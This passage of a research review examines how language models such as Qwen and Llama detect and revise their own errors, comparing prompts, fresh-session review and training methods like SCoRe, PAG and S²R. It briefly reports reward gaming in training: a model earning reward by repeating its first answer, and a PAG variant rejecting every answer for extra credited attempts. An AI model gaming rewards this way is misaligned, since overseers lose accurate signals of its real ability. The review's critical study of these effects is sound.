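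Within the Qwen2.5 family, P(True) improved with size. On ARC-Challenge, its AUROC rose from 0.765 in the 1.5B model to 0.886 in the 7B model, while the AUROC of the average log-probability stayed at about 0.56. On TruthfulQA, the 1.5B model's AUROC was 0.548 with one prompt wording and 0.620 with another.

The average log-probability is also a weak baseline. The summed log-probability needs no second prompt either, and on TruthfulQA it ranked Qwen2.5 7B's answers better than P(True) did. (The average and the sum sometimes select different answers, so their AUROCs aren't computed on exactly the same answers.) If Qwen2.5 7B may decline the questions it is least confident about until no more than 10% of its remaining answers are wrong, it can answer 46% of ARC-Challenge using P(True) and 33% using the summed log-probability. On TruthfulQA, it can answer 0.3% using P(True) and 12% using the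 summed log-probability.

### Checking without being asked

Other research looks at how often models check their work unprompted while solving a problem. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

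Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen verified intermediate results and backtracked from failing approaches much more often than Llama. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. Even Llama-3.1-70B showed all four behaviours less often than the small Qwen model, and it rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning strengthens what appears in successful attempts, so it can do little to strengthen a behaviour that the model almost never produces.

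To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 worked Countdown games before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the games in sets, each showing chosen behaviours. After priming with sets that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. It reached only 30 to 35% after priming with either of two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text as long as real reasoning. Priming with wrong solutions that showed the right behaviours worked as well as priming with correct ones. The wrong solutions could not have taught Llama correct answers, so it evidently gained from the habit of checking and backtracking.

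The researchers then changed the pretraining data. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. They trained a control model on a set of equal size drawn from pages with little sign of the behaviours. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the enriched text performed about as well as Qwen, while the control model improved only a little. This is strong evidence, but it covers only one game and one small Llama model.

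Other models can acquire the habit without priming. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten pretrained models on mathematics problems with nearly the same reinforcement learning method and used GPT-4o to identify the behaviours. They matched the difficulty of the problems to each model and gave some weaker models simpler prompts.

| Pretrained model | Mathematics accuracy before | After | Unprompted verification |
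|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Rose about 3 to 4 times from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Rose about 3 to 4 times from a low level |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | High from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | Stayed low |

The rise in Llama-3.1-8B's verification qualifies the Countdown finding by showing that Llama models don't always need priming, though the smaller Llama may have started from too low a level on Countdown. Llama did not catch up with Qwen even with more verification, and Mistral's accuracy more than tripled with hardly any verification.

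*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a similar gap between checking and accuracy. The pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which was trained from it, wrote them more often, but more self-reflection did not necessarily mean more correct answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several other studies that found reflection or error correction in pretrained models, and traces the word "wait" back through one model's pretraining.

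### Why Llama and Qwen seem to swap places

Yang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama 3 revised its wrong answers on GSM8K more readily than instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 when asked to answer again. Gandhi and colleagues studied the first attempts of pretrained models on Countdown, and found that Qwen verified and backtracked more than Llama without being asked. These results are compatible because a model can write many checks without changing its answer, and can also change an answer on request that it never checked.

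Unprompted checking is at best an unproven explanation for Qwen2.5's low CS on GSM8K. If Qwen corrected its easy errors during the first attempt, only harder ones would be left for the second. But Lu and colleagues found in a keyword search that such checks were as rare in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models as in Llama 3. The search could have missed checks phrased in other words, and Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen move from stating its checks to silently trying one solution after another. Unprompted checking also would not explain why Qwen2.5 revised more than Llama 3 on MMLU.

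### Which explanations have experimental support

Yang and colleagues suspected that pretraining data affects how readily a model family revises its answers, because models from the same series behaved alike. But models in a series usually share later training too, which could also explain the similarity. The researchers say the underlying reasons remain unknown.

Experiments do support the role of pretraining data in *unprompted* checking and in how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment than the one with enriched web pages. Under reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B tended to state a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit, while Qwen2.5-3B wrote steadily longer, coherent solutions. The researchers then gave Llama models additional pretraining, first on 200 billion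 tokens of math-heavy text and then on 20 billion tokens of mixtures that included worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size on mathematics.

The quality of the text mattered as well as its subject. In smaller trials, one collection of mathematical web pages greatly improved the later reinforcement learning, while another barely helped. Adding examples of long reasoning, which can include reflection and backtracking, improved results further but made the training unstable.

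Wang and colleagues used more than 20,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues did. Countdown may have required less because it needs only basic arithmetic and a tendency to search, whereas mathematics benchmarks also require knowledge. *OctoThinker* therefore shows that data can close the gap in accuracy, but not that checking is the reason.

Pretraining affects where a model starts, but later training can also create or remove the habit. A thousand priming examples were enough to give it to Llama, and priming with empty reasoning stopped Qwen from exploring it. Zeng and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could suppress the later development of reasoning behaviours.

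Differences in task ability probably explain much of the contrast in Phalod's experiment, where P(True) failed in models that could barely do the test. But they can't explain the BoolQ results, where five models with similar accuracy had CS values between 1.2% and 45.5%. These comparisons are observational, because nobody varied ability while holding the rest of the training constant.

None of these experiments measured CL and CS after changing the pretraining data, so the cause of the differences in prompted revision is still unknown. DeepSeek's distilled models could help test this, because DeepSeek trained both Llama and Qwen models on text from R1. Measuring CL and CS for a Llama and a Qwen version of similar size, on questions both first answered correctly and questions both first got wrong, would show how much of the difference remains when the later training is nearly the same.

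## Getting a model to revise wrong answers and keep right ones

A new prompt or training method can raise accuracy after revision without making a model better at spotting its errors. The model may give better first answers, or it may change right and wrong answers alike more readily, which can raise accuracy when most of its first answers are wrong. To distinguish these effects from better error detection, researchers need the accuracy of the first answers, the share of right answers that stay right (CL) and the share of wrong answers that become right (CS).

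### Prompts that stress confidence or criticism

Yang and colleagues tested how much prompt wording alone affects whether a model revises its answers. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B for second answers with three prompts. One repeated the question, one stressed confidence in the first answer, and one stressed criticism of it.

| Prompt | Average CL | Average CS | Accuracy on GSM8K | On MMLU | On BoolQ |
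|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Question repeated | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

The accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from the first-answer accuracy, CL and CS. For criticism on MMLU, the calculation uses a CS of 36.0% instead of the printed 26.0%, which does not match the paper's own average. Both special prompts did worse than repeating the question on all three tests, and the criticism prompt left accuracy below that of the first answers.

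Moving along this trade-off changes accuracy by

Acc1 × (change in CL) + (1 − Acc1) × (change in CS)

Compared with repeating the question, the criticism prompt lowered CL by an average of 23.1 points and raised CS by 19.4. Given those changes, it helps only if fewer than about 46% of the first answers are right. The confidence prompt raised CL by 5.3 points and lowered CS by 14.7, so it helps only if more than about 74% are right. Llama's first-answer accuracy was between these limits on every test. The limits are rough, since CL and CS would change with the questions and the model.

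On BoolQ, the wording of the prompt changed how readily Llama gave up an answer, but it did not help Llama tell right answers from wrong ones. If we again count a kept answer as an approved one, the criterion (c) is about −0.8 when the question is repeated, −1.6 with the confidence prompt and 0.1 with the criticism prompt. Sensitivity (d′) falls from 0.55 with the repeated question to a little over 0.4 with each of the other two prompts.

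Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues showed Llama four examples, each of a model either keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one. CL rose and CS fell when most of the examples showed a model keeping its answer, and the reverse happened when most showed a correction. With two of each, Llama behaved much as it did with no examples.

A prompt that makes a model change many answers can still help a user decide which answers to trust. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), a simple request to rethink led to more changes than a more complex one did. An answer the model kept after the simple request deserved more trust than before, but keeping it after the complex request was little reason to trust it more.

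In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed prompting the model to review its answer, keep it if very confident, and otherwise change it. They contrasted this with prompting the model to find problems with its answer, which Liu and colleagues found can lead models to give up right answers.

Li and colleagues report that the conditional prompt improves self-correction. But a fault-finding prompt is a weak baseline, because any wording that discourages needless changes will protect right answers. The conditional prompt also lets the model keep an error it is confident about. A prompt that improved error detection would raise CL without lowering CS, compared with repeating the question. Yang and colleagues tested a confidence prompt that drew on Li and colleagues' work, and it did not do both.

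The same doubt applies to adding "Wait" after an error, because Tsui tested this only on wrong answers. It also applies to presenting an answer as the user's, because this lowers the model's confidence in right answers too.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Another option is to have the model review its answer without seeing the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* tests this on 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them three times under each of four conditions.

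| Review | Reported problems that were planted errors | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, computed for each text and then averaged. The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The fresh session found about as many planted errors as the single review, and its small lead came from reporting fewer other problems, which were apparent false alarms.

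An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review. The revised version excludes one run of that condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The original sessions also produced reviews in Korean, while the fresh sessions produced them in English. The experiment ended with the review, so it doesn't show whether a fresh session leads to better revisions.

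### A second attempt triggered by uncertainty

A program can also read a model's uncertainty from its answer probabilities and request a second attempt only when the uncertainty is high. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. With ten options, H is 0 if one option has all the probability and about 2.3 if all are equally likely. Sun's program asked again if H was above a threshold or if the top option's probability was below another. The second prompt showed the question and the first answer, mentioned the uncertainty, and told the model to discard its answer and start from first principles.

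Sun tested this on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Questions asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 84.0% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.4% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.4% | 82.6% | 65.2% |

On the questions it answered twice, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 2,912 wrong answers and changed only 107 right answers to wrong ones. That is a CS of 69% and a CL of 97%, far better than with the prompts above. But its first answers were suspiciously poor in some subjects. It got 14% right in history and 16% in law, compared with 81% in business. Sun quotes results in which the much smaller Llama 3 70B scores 57% in history and 40% in law. DeepSeek's first attempts may often have lacked proper reasoning or been misread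 during scoring. Either way, much of the gain probably comes from repairing bad first attempts.

Sun argues that the second prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the result, because that prompt did worse than the ordinary first prompt when used on its own. But the second prompt referred to a previous output that didn't exist, so this wasn't a fair test of whether better instructions would have improved the first answer.

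The uncertainty trigger saved computation but did not add accuracy. Asking every question again gave 84.4%, slightly more than the targeted method. The trigger also left 510 wrong answers untouched because DeepSeek-V3.2 was confident in them, and these are the errors that overconfidence makes hardest to correct. (The paper gives two different pairs of thresholds for the main experiment, but final accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across the 16 pairs it tried.)

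### Training on examples of revision

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to revise, but the mix of examples matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, using two methods. One used the model's own successful corrections, and the other paired its wrong answers with right ones. They then repeated each method with added examples in which a right answer stays right.

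| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

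The last two columns are shares of all problems. Pairing wrong answers with right ones turned a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 1.8, but almost all of that improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. With the extra examples, the model corrected no wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a similar mixture. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, on examples that contained a question and a first answer and ended with the right answer. In some examples the first answer was right, and in others it was wrong. The BoolQ results show what each part of the mixture does:

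| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and right answers only | 63.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 42.8% |
| First answer always right | 53.8% | 53.8% | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| First answer always wrong | 58.8% | 41.5% | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| Mixture | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

The model trained only on wrong first answers learned to reverse nearly every answer, so its CS was 98.9% but its CL was low. Training on a mixture of right and wrong first answers improved both. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the mixture raised d′ from about 0.5 to 1.2 and left the criterion almost unchanged, at about −0.4. This is good evidence that training, unlike the prompts, can improve a model's ability to tell which of its answers to change.

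Weak first answers can't explain the gain either, because the model trained on the mixture gave second answers that were 10 points more accurate than the conventionally trained model's first answers. The corresponding gain was 5 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU, although CS on MMLU fell from 28.6% to 24.0%. It is unclear why training on a mixture worked here but stopped all revision in Gemini. The models, tasks and training data all differed, and Yang and colleagues found that the proportions in the mixture matter, with the best BoolQ results when about 40% of the first answers were right.

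### Why reinforcement learning can teach a model to repeat itself

Kumar and colleagues found that as training on fixed examples went on, a model got better at correcting the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model practise on its own errors.

A model trained to answer twice and rewarded for right answers can earn that reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points by revising, so copying its first answer would have raised its second-attempt accuracy by the same amount. A model that always copies makes no successful corrections, so training has none to reinforce. Its final accuracy can still rise, so the failure shows only if researchers report accuracy on both attempts.

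SCoRe, a method developed by Kumar and colleagues, uses two training stages to teach a model to correct its own answers. The first stage rewards right second answers and penalizes first answers that move away from those of the starting model, so the model can't succeed by solving everything on the first attempt. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for making a wrong answer right, with a matching penalty for making a right answer wrong.

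On MATH, the starting model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts. SCoRe improved this change by 15.6 points, so the trained model gained only about 4 points from its second attempt. Part of the original loss may have come from the prompt, which told the model that its solution might contain an error.

### PAG: revising only after a detected error

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, request a second answer only when the model has rejected its first. The model

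1. writes a solution
2. writes a check that ends in a verdict
3. stops if it approved the solution, and otherwise writes a new one.

During training, a program checks each solution against the known answer. A solution earns 1 if it is right, a verdict earns 1 if it judges the solution correctly, and either earns 0 otherwise. Revised solutions also get a bonus or penalty like SCoRe's.

The training credits each reward only to the step that earned it. When Jiang and colleagues removed this separation, the model began to reject every answer, because a rejection led to another attempt and was also credited with that attempt's reward. When they instead made the model revise every time, it soon went back to repeating its answers. These tests are good evidence that separate rewards and selective revision both matter.

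The three starting models were all instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 before and after self-correction:

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 76.0% → 76.1% |
| One attempt | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 79.5% → 80.2% |
| Two attempts, always revising | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 80.0% → 81.2% |
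| SCoRe (reimplemented) | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 79.5% → 81.5% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 80.3% → 82.3% |

Without training, self-correction either barely changed accuracy or lowered it. PAG gave the best final accuracy in all three models, but most of the improvement came from better first answers. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, final accuracy rose by 12.8 points, 9.0 of which came from better first answers. In Llama 3 8B, revision raised accuracy half as much with PAG as with SCoRe, but PAG's final accuracy was higher because its first answers were better.

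The verdicts are clearer evidence that error detection improved. After PAG, Qwen2.5 1.5B approved 91.2% of its right answers and flagged 65.8% of its wrong ones. The 7B model approved 94.2% and flagged 76.4%. These rates give d′ values of about 1.8 and 2.3, respectively, with only a mild bias towards approval.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Before training, the 1.5B model reportedly approved 52.9% of its right answers and flagged 4.4% of its wrong ones. A model that flags so few errors should approve nearly all its right answers, so many of its replies probably contained no readable verdict and counted as mistakes. PAG may therefore have partly taught the model how to format its verdicts.

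Detection is also no longer the main obstacle for the trained 1.5B model, which still can't fix most of the errors it finds. Out of 100 problems, it gets about 38 wrong and flags 25 of those, along with five or six right answers. Revising the flagged answers raises accuracy by 3 points. Even if the model spoiled every right answer it flagged, it corrected at most eight or nine of the 25 errors.

### S²R: rewarding answers and checks

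In S²R, the model can solve and check a problem several times in one response. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned each starting model on 3,100 to 4,600 examples built from MATH problems. Each example contains one to four attempts, with more attempts for problems that were harder for the model. The wrong attempts come from the model itself, and each is followed by a phrase such as "Wait, let me recheck my solution" and a check that finds the error. The last attempt is always right. The model learns to produce the checks and the final solution, but not the wrong attempts.

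GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any with a wrong verdict. They asked GPT-4 to verify the answer without solving the problem again, which is hard for models. Given that instruction, GPT-4o did so in only 44 of 100 cases.

The trained model used such a check in one of its responses. The problem was to find a vector whose cross product with a given vector equals a third vector. A cross product is perpendicular to both vectors that produce it, so the dot product of the answer and the third vector must be zero. The model calculated a dot product of 2,700 and rejected its answer. This kind of check can quickly rule out a wrong answer, but an answer that passes may still be wrong.

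Ma and colleagues compared this kind of check with re-solving on MATH-500. The last two columns follow from the two rates before them:

| Starting model | Check | Right answers approved | Wrong answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 1.58 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Other means | 77.3% | 78.2% | 1.53 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 1.75 | −0.42 |
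| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Other means | 76.2% | 70.1% | 1.24 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 1.52 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Other means | 82.8% | 68.0% | 1.42 | −0.24 |

Checking answers by means other than re-solving the problem caught more errors in all three models, because the models rejected answers more readily. The researchers suggest that a model is more easily swayed by the first solution when it re-solves the problem. But d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, was no higher for the other checks, and in Qwen2 7B it was clearly lower.

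The table labels its rows by starting model, but it probably describes models after fine-tuning. Its rates cover only the first check in each response, and a separate overall figure includes later checks, but the starting models weren't trained to write a series of checks. The paper also defines its metrics for "post-trained models", though it doesn't specify explicitly which versions were tested. So the Qwen2.5-Math 7B rows don't show how a pretrained model checks its answers.

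After fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The outcome reward is +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The step reward gives +1 or −1 to each solution and check. They judged whether a step did better than expected by comparing it with other steps that followed the same sequence of successes and failures.

| Starting model | Before | After fine-tuning | Plus outcome reward | Plus step reward |
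|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 83.4% |

The 30-point jump for Qwen2.5-Math 7B comes almost entirely from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same number of long reasoning examples without S²R's format took the model to 80.2%, so most of the jump doesn't depend on learning to self-correct. The changes after reinforcement learning are better evidence of self-correction. With either reward, the model detected and corrected more of its errors than the fine-tuned version did, and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. If it had only become more willing to change its answers, it would have changed more right answers to wrong ones.

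### Training only to verify

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether training a model only to judge its answers also makes it better at giving them, using the three Qwen2.5 models whose verdicts improved after such training. Each model wrote solutions, and a program labelled them right or wrong. The researchers dropped questions the model never solved and kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The model received a reward only for correct verdicts, so approving every solution would have earned half the possible reward.

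Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem, was as follows:

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training models to verify answers worked about as well as training them to solve problems, and verification training led to much shorter solutions. The 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens. In all three models, alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve problems.

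These are first answers, so they don't show that the models revise better. In a closer test of revision, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and let the models continue. The model trained to verify recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve recovered only a little more often. Every partial solution contained a mistake, though, so this test can't show whether the verification-trained model would have left correct reasoning unchanged.

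A vote among several solutions gives some evidence on that point. Counting the 1.5B model's own verdicts in the vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4% when the model had been trained to verify, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% when the model had been trained to solve. Merely rejecting more answers would not improve a vote in this way, but the gain is only six problems.

Apart from SCoRe, these training experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most used mathematics, where a program can check every answer during training. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* covers more kinds of tasks, including commonsense reasoning and programming, and reports that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. Results from small models may not carry over to strong reasoning models. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, strong reasoning models gained less from checking their own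 answers after post-training.
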